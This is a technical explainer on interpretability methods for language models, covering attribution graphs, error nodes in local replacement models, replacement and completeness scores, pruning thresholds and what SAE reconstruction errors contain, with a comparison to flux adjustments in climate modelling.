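If a dictionary contained no features, its reconstruction would be zero everywhere, and each error vector would equal the entire output of an MLP. The local replacement model would still match the original exactly. Its graph would consist of embeddings, error nodes and logits, and the edges into each logit would add up correctly. A researcher could learn from this graph which layers and tokens raised the logit, but not how any MLP computed its output, because no edges lead into an error node.

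Now imagine a dictionary whose encoder and decoder vectors come from a random number generator. Some of its features will be active on any prompt, and their sum will be an arbitrary vector. Take the MLP from the two-dimensional example, whose output was y = (3, 1), and suppose that two random features are active. Feature C has activation 2 and decoder vector (−1, 1), and feature D has activation 1 and decoder vector (1, 2). Together they give ŷ = (−1, 4), so the error is (4, −3). Its squared length is 25, while that of y is only 10. If we leave the later features P and Q as they were, with encoders (1, 1) and (1, −1), the edges are:

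| Source | Edge to P | Edge to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature C | 0 | −4 |
| Random feature D | 3 | −1 |
| Error node | 1 | 7 |
| Preactivation | 4 | 2 |

The preactivations are the same as with the trained features A and B. The feature that appears to supply three quarters of P's preactivation is noise, although it makes the graph look fairly informative about P.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. The corrected model is certain to match the original exactly whether its dictionary is trained, random or empty, so the match is no evidence that the features correspond to anything in the original model. The replacement model without error terms can fail to match the original, and often does, so a match there is some evidence of that correspondence.

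The match is still useful as a check on the software. *DifFRACT* reports this check on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps. It uses the local replacement model for one step and the original model for the others, and compares the results with those of the original on 512 prompts. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.985 with the first step replaced and 1.0000 with the last step replaced. With transcoders at all four steps and no error terms, it was 0.784. A low score with the error terms in place would have pointed to a mistake in the code or the arithmetic, but a high score doesn't show how good the transcoders are.

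### Agreement at one point

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simpler function that agrees with a complicated one near a chosen point but diverges from it farther away. Similarly, the local replacement model agrees with the original on the recorded prompt but may behave differently once something changes.

The comparison is somewhat generous. The usual Taylor approximation, the tangent line, has both the value and the slope of the function at the chosen point. The error terms secure only the value. To see the difference, suppose that an MLP has a single number x as its input and computes x², and that x was 3 on the recorded prompt. The table shows what several stand-ins give at x = 3 and after a change in the input:

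| | x = 3 | x = 3.1 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x² | 9 | 9.61 | 16 |
| Tangent line, 6x − 9 | 9 | 9.60 | 15 |
| Fairly good transcoder, 5x − 7, with error 1 | 9 | 9.50 | 14 |
| Random transcoder, −2x + 20, with error −5 | 9 | 8.80 | 7 |
| Empty dictionary, with error 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 9 |

All of them match the original exactly at 3. At 3.1, the random transcoder moves in the wrong direction and the empty dictionary doesn't move.

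The reason is that the error term remains at its recorded value while everything else changes. Write e(x) for the error that one would compute at input x, and x₀ for the recorded input. If the input changes by δ, the original MLP gives y(x₀ + δ), and the corrected transcoder gives ŷ(x₀ + δ) + e(x₀). The difference between them is

[y(x₀ + δ) − ŷ(x₀ + δ)] − e(x₀) = e(x₀ + δ) − e(x₀)

So the mistake in the response is the amount by which the error would have changed if the researcher had recomputed it. Even a large error would do no harm if it stayed the same for every nearby input, while a small error that varied rapidly with the input could make the response badly wrong. A researcher can't tell which case applies from the recorded error vector alone, because it is the value of e at a single point.

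These mistakes can also build up from layer to layer, as reconstruction errors do in the uncorrected replacement model.

### Perturbing both models

To test how closely the responses agree, Ameisen and colleagues made changes in both their 18-layer model and its local replacement model and compared the effects. They changed the activations at one token by adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random vector, or changing a feature at an earlier layer. They considered the last the most realistic, because a random vector may lie in directions the model hardly uses, and the encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement is most sensitive. They held the attention patterns fixed in both models and the error terms constant in the local replacement model, where previously inactive features could become active. They then calculated the net change in each model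 at each later layer by subtracting the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones.

One layer after the intervention, the two net changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The agreement is reasonable but far from the perfect match on the unperturbed prompt. If the vectors compared are those of the residual stream, even an empty dictionary would give a cosine similarity above zero, because both models carry the added vector forward. A trained dictionary should then be judged by how much it improves on an empty one.

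The discrepancies compounded over several layers. The direction of the change deteriorated gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues call the errors in its size catastrophic. They suspect that normalization caused these errors. When a perturbation makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, which dampens the effect, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the recorded number.

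Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. This is possible because a dictionary can reconstruct the outputs accurately on the recorded inputs without accurately predicting how they change when the inputs change, as the formula for e(x₀ + δ) − e(x₀) indicates. A graph with smaller error nodes therefore doesn't necessarily describe the original's mechanisms better. Transcoders trained separately for each layer had about the same directional accuracy as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries it grew somewhat faster from there.

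A transcoder can reconstruct every output perfectly while skipping steps that the original model takes, as the toy models in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* illustrate.

### Why the case studies succeeded anyway

These results are surprising given the case studies in the same paper, where interventions on the original model mostly had the effects that the graphs suggested. In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unaffected, and the last digit was what adding 9 to itself would give. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas the same reasoning would suggest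 92. They advise treating such numerology with caution.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that several factors together explain the gap, and by their own account the case-study experiments were much less demanding tests. They usually changed a whole group of related features at once and checked only whether other features and the output went up or down. They also tried the intervention at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. A graph implies far more, since it assigns a number to the effect of every feature on every other. A local replacement model could pass many such tests if it got the directions of effects roughly right but their sizes badly wrong.

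The interventions also had to be strong. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the output enough, so the researchers set features to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym example, reversing the feature that promotes an A in second place had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. They take this as a sign that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms, even where a feature plays the role the graph assigns it.

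### Ablations, and edges that are bound to pass

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on a finer scale, by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, in the original model. To ablate a feature, they removed its contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of three layers, held those outputs at the resulting values, and ran the original model from there with its attention patterns fixed. They then compared the change in each later feature with the influence that the graph implies through both direct edges and indirect paths.

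The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. So the features with the most influence in the graph tended to be those whose removal mattered most. But a ranking doesn't show how large the effects are, and the comparison also left out their signs, because the researchers' measure of influence has none. In a related test on the output, influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than direct edges did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

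Part of this agreement follows from the design of the experiment, because an ablation in the original model removes the contribution that a direct edge measures. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention patterns are frozen, such experiments almost have to confirm direct edges. Confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention extends to the layer where the target feature takes its input.

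Even the random dictionary would pass. Feature D, which is noise, contributed (1, 2) to the MLP output of (3, 1). Without it the output is (2, −1), so P's preactivation falls from 4 to 1 and Q's rises from 2 to 3. D's edges, 3 to P and −1 to Q, imply exactly these changes.

An intervention is a real test only of a graph's indirect effects. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of some token. If a researcher suppresses A, B is almost certain to drop. Whether C and the token's logit also drop depends on how the original MLPs respond, and the graph can be wrong about that. Because influence includes direct edges, some of the correlation of 0.72 would presumably appear with any dictionary. Running the same test with a random dictionary would show how much.

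*DifFRACT* explicitly distinguishes internal consistency from faithfulness. Each of its graphs explains the preactivation of one target feature, apart from a constant that the method sets aside. Dropping the weakest edges typically left 4 to 6 percent of the sum missing from the graph, and simplifying the graph further raised this to 8 to 11 percent. These figures don't measure whether the original model works in the way the graph depicts. An ablation inside the local replacement model wouldn't measure that either, because the graph came from that model and so has to agree with it.

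The researchers therefore ablated features in the original FLUX.1[schnell]. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed each in turn at a single position, and measured the changes in the other 29. They let the rest of the model, including its attention patterns, respond to each removal. The average Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.68 for targets in the part of the model that processes the image and 0.55 for targets in the part that processes the prompt. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs of features with similar influence in the graph could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects.

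The graphs with the least error did not do best on this test. For targets in the text part, features supplied 84 percent of the quantity to be explained and error nodes 3.5 percent. For targets in the image part, features supplied only 46 percent and error nodes 30 percent, some of it from features that the researchers had left unexpanded to save computing time. Yet the graphs ranked effects more accurately for the image targets. This difference is weak evidence, because an ordinary linear correlation, which depends mostly on the strongest effects, was about the same for both groups (0.77 and 0.74), and the targets came from case studies rather than a random sample. Still, neither the exact match nor a small share of error made the graphs better at ranking the effects of ablations.

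### Flux adjustments in climate models

Climate scientists once relied on a very similar correction. To predict how the climate will respond to greenhouse gases, they join a model of the atmosphere to a model of the ocean, and the two exchange heat and water at the sea surface. In the 1980s and 1990s, most of these coupled models drifted away from the present climate even when nothing disturbed them, and the drift could be larger than the warming the modelers wanted to study.

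Shackley, Risbey and colleagues (1999), in *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling*, describe the remedy that many groups adopted, called flux adjustment. At the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, it worked as follows:

1. Run the atmosphere model alone, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and record the heat and water that it delivers to the ocean.
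2. Run the ocean model alone, keeping its surface close to the observed temperature and salinity, and record the heat and water that it needs to stay there.
3. Join the models and add the difference between the two sets of flows at the sea surface.

The adjustment varied by season and place but was the same every year. Like an error vector, it was the required value minus the model's value, and it corresponded to no known process. It violated the conservation of heat and water, and in many places it was as large as the flows themselves.

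Adjusted models reproduced the present climate well. The 2001 *Working Group I* report of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, notes that these models had smaller errors in sea surface temperature because modelers had chosen the adjustments to minimize those errors. As with the local replacement model, the agreement came from the correction and was not evidence that the underlying physics was right.

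Modelers then raised the level of carbon dioxide and left the adjustments as they were. They argued that a constant cancels out when one subtracts a run with present-day carbon dioxide from a run with more. But the errors behind the adjustments cancel only if they would have been the same in the warmer climate, which is the condition e(x₀ + δ) = e(x₀) in another setting. One modeler whom Shackley and colleagues surveyed in 1995 gave clouds as an example. If a model has too few low clouds, a flux adjustment can make up for their missing effect on the ocean. A modeler who keeps that adjustment constant as the climate warms implicitly assumes that low clouds don't change, which the respondent considered certainly wrong.

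None of the climate centers that answered the survey had tested whether the response was linear enough for the method to be valid, and some respondents doubted that such a test was possible. Jochem Marotzke and Peter Stone showed with a simple coupled model that an adjustment can give the correct average climate and still leave the response to a disturbance wrong. In 1997, Jonathan Gregory and John Mitchell at Britain's Hadley Centre ran a full-scale model with and without adjustments, increasing carbon dioxide by 1 percent a year in both cases. The model warmed about 30 percent less without adjustments, although the geographical pattern was similar.

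The IPCC considered it unclear whether the difference came from the adjustments or from the errors of the unadjusted model, so the adjusted run wasn't necessarily the wrong one. It also noted that an adjustment can improve the response. For example, melting sea ice amplifies warming, and a model can hardly get this effect right if it starts with too little ice. Error terms have a similar benefit, because they give the features at each layer the inputs they would receive in the original model. Without them, the features would respond to a perturbation from an unrealistic starting point.

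Interpretability researchers can rerun a language model as often as they like, with any change they like, and measure how much its response differs from that of the local replacement model. This is a great advantage over climate scientists, who can't double the carbon dioxide on a second Earth to see which of their models was right.

Climate modelers gradually stopped needing flux adjustments. According to the IPCC (2007), about half of the coupled models in its 2001 report ran without them, and by 2007 most did. The 2001 report linked the success of unadjusted models to better simulation of how the atmosphere and ocean transport heat. In 2007 adjusted models still had smaller errors on average, but the models with the smallest errors in surface temperature and sea level pressure were unadjusted. Nothing forced those models to match the present climate at the sea surface, so their agreement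 with it was some evidence for their physics. However, modelers had also tuned them, in some cases with only loose physical limits on the values they could choose.

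## Measuring how much of a graph depends on error nodes

The local replacement model matches the original model whatever dictionary it uses, so the match doesn't measure how much of a graph the features explain. Three other quantities are relevant: the size of the reconstruction error, the accuracy of the replacement model's output when it runs without error terms, and the influence of the error nodes within a graph. All three tend to improve as dictionaries get larger, but they measure different things and shouldn't be substituted for one another. A dictionary can be the worst of a group on one measure and second best on another.

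### Reconstruction error and output accuracy

A common measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For one layer it is

FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here ȳ is the MLP's average output over many tokens, so a dictionary that always returned ȳ would have an FVU of 100 percent. Zhuo and colleagues calculate each layer's FVU on text not used in training and average over the layers. They exclude tokens with extremely large activations, and almost all of these tokens are the first in their text.

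FVU is a ratio of squared distances, so it makes errors look smaller than they are. The best of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared had an FVU of 27 percent. The square root of 0.27 is about 0.52, so a typical error vector was about half as long as the typical distance between an MLP's output and its average output.

Ameisen and colleagues report lower normalized errors for their two models (11.5 and 21.7 percent). Such gaps arise partly because some MLPs are easier to imitate than others. In the diffusion model that *DifFRACT* examines, the transcoders had lower errors in the part that processes the prompt than in the part that processes the image. This is probably because the MLPs in the text part mostly pass the prompt's features through with little change, so a low error may mean only that an MLP does little to its input.

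Output accuracy depends on how errors from many layers combine. The uncorrected replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this comparison a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere can make the output wrong. The comparison also doesn't show which error caused a mismatch.

Neither figure describes a particular graph. FVU averages over tokens, layers and directions, while a graph concerns one output on one prompt, where a few directions may matter a lot. In the two-dimensional example, an error with 4 percent of the output's squared length supplied almost half of Q's preactivation. One has to follow the error nodes' edges to the output to find out how much a graph depends on them.

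### From edges to influence

An error node can affect the output directly or through features, which may pass its contribution on to further features. Ameisen and colleagues add up all these routes with a matrix. To build it, they replace every edge weight with its absolute value (or set negative edges to zero), then divide the edges into each node by their total so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, rows are targets, columns are sources, and each entry is the source's direct share of the target's input.

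Multiplying A by itself gives the routes with two edges. The entry of A² for target t and source s is the sum of A(t,v) · A(v,s) over all intermediate nodes v, which takes every two-edge path from s to t and multiplies the shares along it. Likewise, A³ covers paths with three edges, and so on. The total influence is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + …

There is a shortcut for this sum. If one multiplies I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ by I − A, where I is the identity matrix, almost everything cancels and only I − Aⁿ⁺¹ remains. Edges in an attribution graph always run forward through the model, so no path can go on forever, and Aⁿ⁺¹ is zero once n reaches the number of edges in the longest path. The sum that begins with I is then exactly the inverse of I − A, and subtracting I gives

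B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This step is exact. The toy graph in *One Nonlinearity Left* (mohakchugh.is-a.dev) has 306 active nodes in eight layers, and the eighth power of A is exactly zero.

Consider a graph with one token, one error node, one feature F and one logit. The logit takes 0.6 of its input from F, 0.2 from the token and 0.2 from the error node. F takes 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the error node. No path has more than two edges, so B = A + A², and the influence of each node on the logit is:

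| Source | Direct | Through F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Error node | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Feature F | 0.60 | | 0.60 |

The totals for the token and the error node add up to 1, because every path traced backward from the logit ends at one of them. F's 0.60 is the part of their influence that passes through F, so it is already included in that sum.

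Real graphs often have several logits, and researchers usually average their rows of B, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already make up 95 percent of the probability. Zhuo and colleagues use only the most likely token.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

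The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. A path counts toward the score only if it starts at a token. In the small graph, the score is 0.65.

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node, one takes the share of its direct input that comes from tokens and features, and then averages these shares with weights equal to each node's influence on the logit. The logit itself has a weight of 1. In the small graph, non-error nodes supply 0.8 of the logit's input and 0.75 of F's, and F has a weight of 0.6, so the score is

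(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) = 1.25 / 1.6 ≈ 0.78

This calculation averages over the two nodes that have inputs, as the formula of Zhuo and colleagues specifies. Other descriptions are less exact. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) refers to the input edges of "each node", which could include tokens and error nodes even though they have no inputs. In the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues, such nodes stay in the matrix as rows of zeros. A program that calculated 1 minus the error share for every row would count all of these nodes, even the error nodes, as perfectly explained, and the small graph would score 0.87. A program that added up the non-error shares would count them as 0, and the graph would score 0.48.

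A relation between the two scores helps to tell which version a paper used. At each node with inputs, some influence enters from error nodes, and the amount is the node's weight times the error share of its input. Added up over all nodes, these amounts are the total influence of the error nodes, which is 1 minus the replacement score. To get 1 minus the completeness score, one divides the same sum by the sum of the weights. That sum of weights turns out to be the average number of edges on a path from a token or error node to the logit, if each path counts in proportion to its strength. So

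1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / average path length

In the small graph, paths with one edge carry 0.4 of the influence and paths with two edges carry 0.6, so the average length weighted by influence is 1.6 edges. Dividing 0.35 by 1.6 gives about 0.22.

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one CLT graph. The formula gives an average path length of 0.39 / 0.20, or about two edges. If their average had counted tokens and error nodes as perfectly explained, the true path length would be one edge shorter, so nearly all influence would go straight to the logit without passing through any feature. That is hard to believe, so they probably averaged only over nodes that have inputs.

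The formula also shows a weakness of the completeness score. Longer paths raise it, even when the graph explains no more of the computation. Suppose the small graph had a second feature F′, between F and the logit, that only passed on F's contribution. The replacement score would still be 0.65, but the average path would now have 2.2 edges and completeness would rise from 0.78 to 0.84. The replacement score is therefore better for comparing dictionaries that produce paths of different lengths.

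### What absolute values hide

Both scores ignore the signs of the edges. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. Its preactivation is 2, and the error node supplies half of that. But the absolute values add to 20, so the error node's share in the matrix A is 5 percent. Setting negative edges to zero instead would give 1/11, or 9 percent, which is still far below half.

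A can also overstate the influence of error nodes. If a feature receives +10 from another feature and +5 and −5 from two error nodes, the errors cancel, but half of the feature's input in A is still attributed to them.

Absolute values still have advantages over signed shares. The signed shares in the first example would be 5, −4.5 and 0.5, and multiplying such numbers along a path with many edges could produce enormous values. If a node's inputs cancelled exactly, its signed shares would be undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by zero. Absolute values keep every share between 0 and 1, and they credit a node for a strong effect even when other nodes counteract it. The drawback is that neither score shows whether a feature, or the output, would have been different without the error.

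Cancellation also means that a dictionary can score better without describing the model any better. If a dictionary represents a contribution of +1 with a single feature, and the error adds another +1, the error's share is 50 percent. If another dictionary represents the same +1 as the sum of +10 and −9, the error's share falls to 5 percent, although the reconstruction is no more accurate.

The scores also don't test whether the features mean anything. With the random dictionary from the previous section, P received 3 from a feature that was pure noise and 1 from the error node, so 75 percent of its input came from non-error nodes, the same share as for F in the small graph.

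### Scores for different kinds of dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues compare a CLT with per-layer transcoders, which have the same total number of features (10 million), on a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with the word "telephone":

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the important nodes in both graphs get about a fifth of their input from error nodes. The replacement scores are far apart because the paths differ in length. The formula above gives an average path length of about two edges in the CLT graph and nearly three in the other, and error can enter at each additional edge.

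The two dictionaries differed in a similar way on another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT needed only features from the first layer. If a per-layer transcoder misses one link of such a chain, nobody can trace the path back any further. The CLT avoids this risk, but if the original model amplifies "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the CLT graph omits those steps, and its higher replacement score doesn't reflect the omission.

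These figures are for a single prompt. On average over the 260 evaluation prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores most, while adding features brought large but diminishing gains. Ameisen and colleagues use both scores to track progress in training dictionaries and to find prompts on which the method does badly, rather than as targets to maximize for their own sake.

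Zhuo and colleagues held the language model and the prompts constant and varied the rule that decides which features are active. They trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 features per layer:

| Rule | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
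| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each of the 36 layers. Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest overall, so it can use more features in the middle layers, where the MLPs are hardest to imitate. It used between 12 and 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one in the last layer on average. Its reconstruction was worse than Per-Layer TopK's in the last nine layers but better in the other 27.

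Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects the strongest features across a whole batch of training tokens. Running it on a single prompt requires a fixed threshold for each feature, which the researchers had to estimate after training. The thresholds were too high, so only 289 features were active. The FVU rose from 26.98 percent during training to 29.04 percent. JumpReLU exceeded its target of 360 active features because the penalty meant to enforce the target weakens as the number of features approaches it.

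The CLT with the lowest FVU also has the highest scores. Among the other three, however, the replacement score rises slightly as FVU gets worse, although two of them are nearly tied. JumpReLU reconstructs the MLPs worst in every comparison with the other rules but still comes second on both scores.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's second place to its 452 active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. This is plausible, but the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because Cross-Layer BatchTopK has 71 fewer active features than Per-Layer TopK and a higher FVU, yet the same replacement score. Having more active features could also help JumpReLU for a reason that reflects less well on it, because large contributions have more chances to cancel, which raises the unsigned total and lowers the error nodes' share. Scoring JumpReLU with 360 active features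 would test the first explanation, and comparing signed with unsigned contributions would test the second.

The differences are modest, and the paper reports averages over 100 prompts without margins of error. Cross-Layer TopK's lead in completeness is also not independent evidence in its favor. The formula gives an average path of roughly four edges for all four CLTs, so a lead of 0.04 over Per-Layer TopK on replacement should come with a lead of about 0.01 on completeness, which is close to the actual 0.008.

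Comparisons between papers are harder to interpret. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its CLTs explained 70 to 80 percent of the variance, much like those for Qwen3-8B, so the large gap in replacement scores can't come from reconstruction error alone. Its models are smaller and have fewer layers, and its prompts were probably different. One of them, 'The opposite of "large" is', scored 0.77. Zhuo and colleagues, by contrast, kept only prompts whose next token was rare, had not appeared earlier in the prompt and was not too easy to predict.

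Scores also depend on the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports both scores for 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. Both increased with the number of turns, possibly because longer conversations spread the computation over more features. Nobody has tested this explanation, so a higher score on a longer prompt is not yet a reason to trust its graph more.

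### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Before reading one, researchers prune it, and the method of Ameisen and colleagues uses the same influence matrix as the scores:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the logits.
2. Keep nodes from the top of the list until they account for 80 percent of the summed influence of all nodes.
3. Recalculate the influence in the smaller graph, and score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence.
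4. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98 percent of the total.

This pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary, but other researchers have adopted them. The *circuit-tracer* package also uses 0.8 and 0.98 as its defaults, according to its PyPI page.

To measure what pruning costs, one calculates the scores again and counts every dropped node as error. In the small graph, dropping F would leave the logit with 0.2 of its input from the token and 0.8 from error, so both scores would fall to 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

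| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by 0.04, or about 0.0004 for each node removed, but cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score ten times as much per node. At the default setting, 30 percent of the input to the important nodes comes from error in this broad sense. Most of the increase since the first row comes from features that are in the dictionary but that the researcher chose not to show.

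Pruning can also hide error nodes. In the small graph, the influences of the token, F and the error node are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.35. The token and F make up 78 percent of the total of 1.6, so by the published pseudocode, a threshold of 80 percent would keep these two and drop the error node. The pruned graph would show the token leading to F and to the logit, but not that over a third of the influence comes from an unexplained source. The scores would still include this influence, because dropped nodes count as error. But if someone calculated the scores from the visible nodes alone and rescaled their shares to add up to 1, the graph would seem to have a perfect replacement score.

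Long prompts raise the same issue before any pruning. Hanna and Ameisen computed incoming edges for at most the 7,500 most influential features per graph, because the full graphs did not fit well in memory and the remaining features were unlikely to be important. A CLT with 360 active features per token exceeds this limit at 21 tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use a similar shortcut for long prompts, and they count untraced features as error while the graph is growing. This is the cautious choice, since nobody has checked where those features' influence comes from.

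### Scores for a summarized graph

The diagrams in published case studies are much smaller than pruned graphs, because researchers merge related features into groups and show only the groups that matter to their account. Ameisen and colleagues choose not to score these diagrams, because many of the omitted features are necessary but uninteresting, and a score would count their omission as error. For example, some features detect a math problem when the prompt asks for a sum.

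Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored diagrams that sort a graph's features into groups, and counted only the grouped features as explained. They used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". Their automatic method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups and reached a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A diagram made by hand for the same prompt used 21 features in five groups and had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

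They then tested whether the groups had the effects that their labels suggested. In prompts about 49 other states, they suppressed the features for the original city, state and capital, amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". The features to suppress always came from the automatic method. The swap worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups for Dallas, and for 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked. The human diagram's replacement score was little more than half that of the automatic one, but it captured the features that determine the answer almost as well.

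When Birardi and Paulo chose features only by their influence on the output, the swap worked for at most 6 of the 49 states, even though these features had more total influence than the automatic groups. A feature can strongly influence the logit for "Austin" because it promotes the names of capitals in general, but amplifying it does not favor Austin over Sacramento. The scores weight every node by this kind of influence, so a graph can score low and still contain the features that distinguish one answer from another, or score high while an error node supplies that distinction.

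## What error nodes contain and what happens when they are removed

The scores for a graph measure how much influence enters through error nodes, but not what that influence consists of. An error node that supplies a third of the influence on a logit might contain a concept the dictionary lacks, in which case a larger dictionary should help. It might also only cancel a mistake the dictionary introduced. Most experiments on this question used SAEs, so applying their results to transcoders requires some caution.

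### Four hypotheses

The error may be harmless noise that later layers do not use. If so, it should disturb the output no more than a random vector of the same length, and removing the error nodes should do little damage.

The error could also consist of features that the dictionary is too small to hold. If so, a larger dictionary would have a smaller error, and a second dictionary trained on the error vectors should find interpretable features. Removing the error should degrade the model's output most on prompts where the missing features matter.

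Some of what a model represents may not be a sparse sum of fixed directions. A model could, for example, spread one quantity thinly over many directions. The resulting error should persist no matter how many features one adds.

The dictionary may also introduce errors of its own, by activating the wrong features or by giving them slightly wrong directions. Suppose a dictionary has learned two true features perfectly, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). It computes each feature's activation as a dot product with the input and keeps only activations above 0.4. Let the input be (1, 0), which contains only the first feature. The dot product with the second is 0.6, so the dictionary wrongly adds 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). The error is (−0.36, −0.48), which only cancels the false contribution and contains no missing concept. With half the input, (0.5, 0), the second feature stays below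 its threshold and the error vanishes. Errors of this kind should vary erratically with the input, and they should change if someone retrains the dictionary from a different random start.

The hypotheses don't exclude one another. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation as

x = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

where the y's are feature directions, the w's are their strengths, and Dense(x) is whatever a sparse sum can't express, including any noise. An SAE learns only the more common features, and it reconstructs each of them as ŵᵢŷᵢ instead of wᵢyᵢ. Its error is therefore

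Σ wᵢyᵢ (missing features) + Dense(x) + Σ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) (learned features)

The last sum is what they call introduced error. (Their equation has it with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the argument.)

### More damage than random errors

Early evidence suggested that errors are not harmless noise. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (March 2024), Gurnee replaced activations in the small model GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Gurnee measured the damage using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

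Over two million tokens, the reconstructions of the residual stream did 2.2 to 4.5 times as much damage as the random points, depending on the layer. For the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Reconstructions tend to be a little too short, but the gap didn't close when Gurnee corrected their length. The gap also didn't require errors to add up across many tokens, because the ratio stayed above 2 when only one token's activation changed. At individual tokens, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, while others did far more.

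Gurnee called the errors pathological and concluded that SAEs make systematic mistakes, so making the errors smaller might not make the SAEs more faithful. Several readers suspected that the comparison with random vectors was misleading, because real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random vector mostly points along directions the model barely uses. One reader took the result as tentative evidence for SAEs, since an error along true feature directions ought to matter more than a random one. Gurnee replied that the SAE's error should then nearly always be worse than the random ones, which it was not.

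The suspicion about the comparison was largely correct. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with a different baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations that varied along the same directions as real ones, and moved the original activation along the difference between the two. They also tried differences between pairs of real activations. Both kinds of difference did roughly as much damage as the SAE's errors. The match was close in layer 6, but in some other layers there was still a gap that they could not explain.

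The errors are less mysterious under this reinterpretation, but they are still harmful. The new baseline is damaging because it changes the activation along directions that matter to the model, and the SAE's errors did about as much damage as those changes. An error consisting of either missing features or wrongly activated ones would behave this way.

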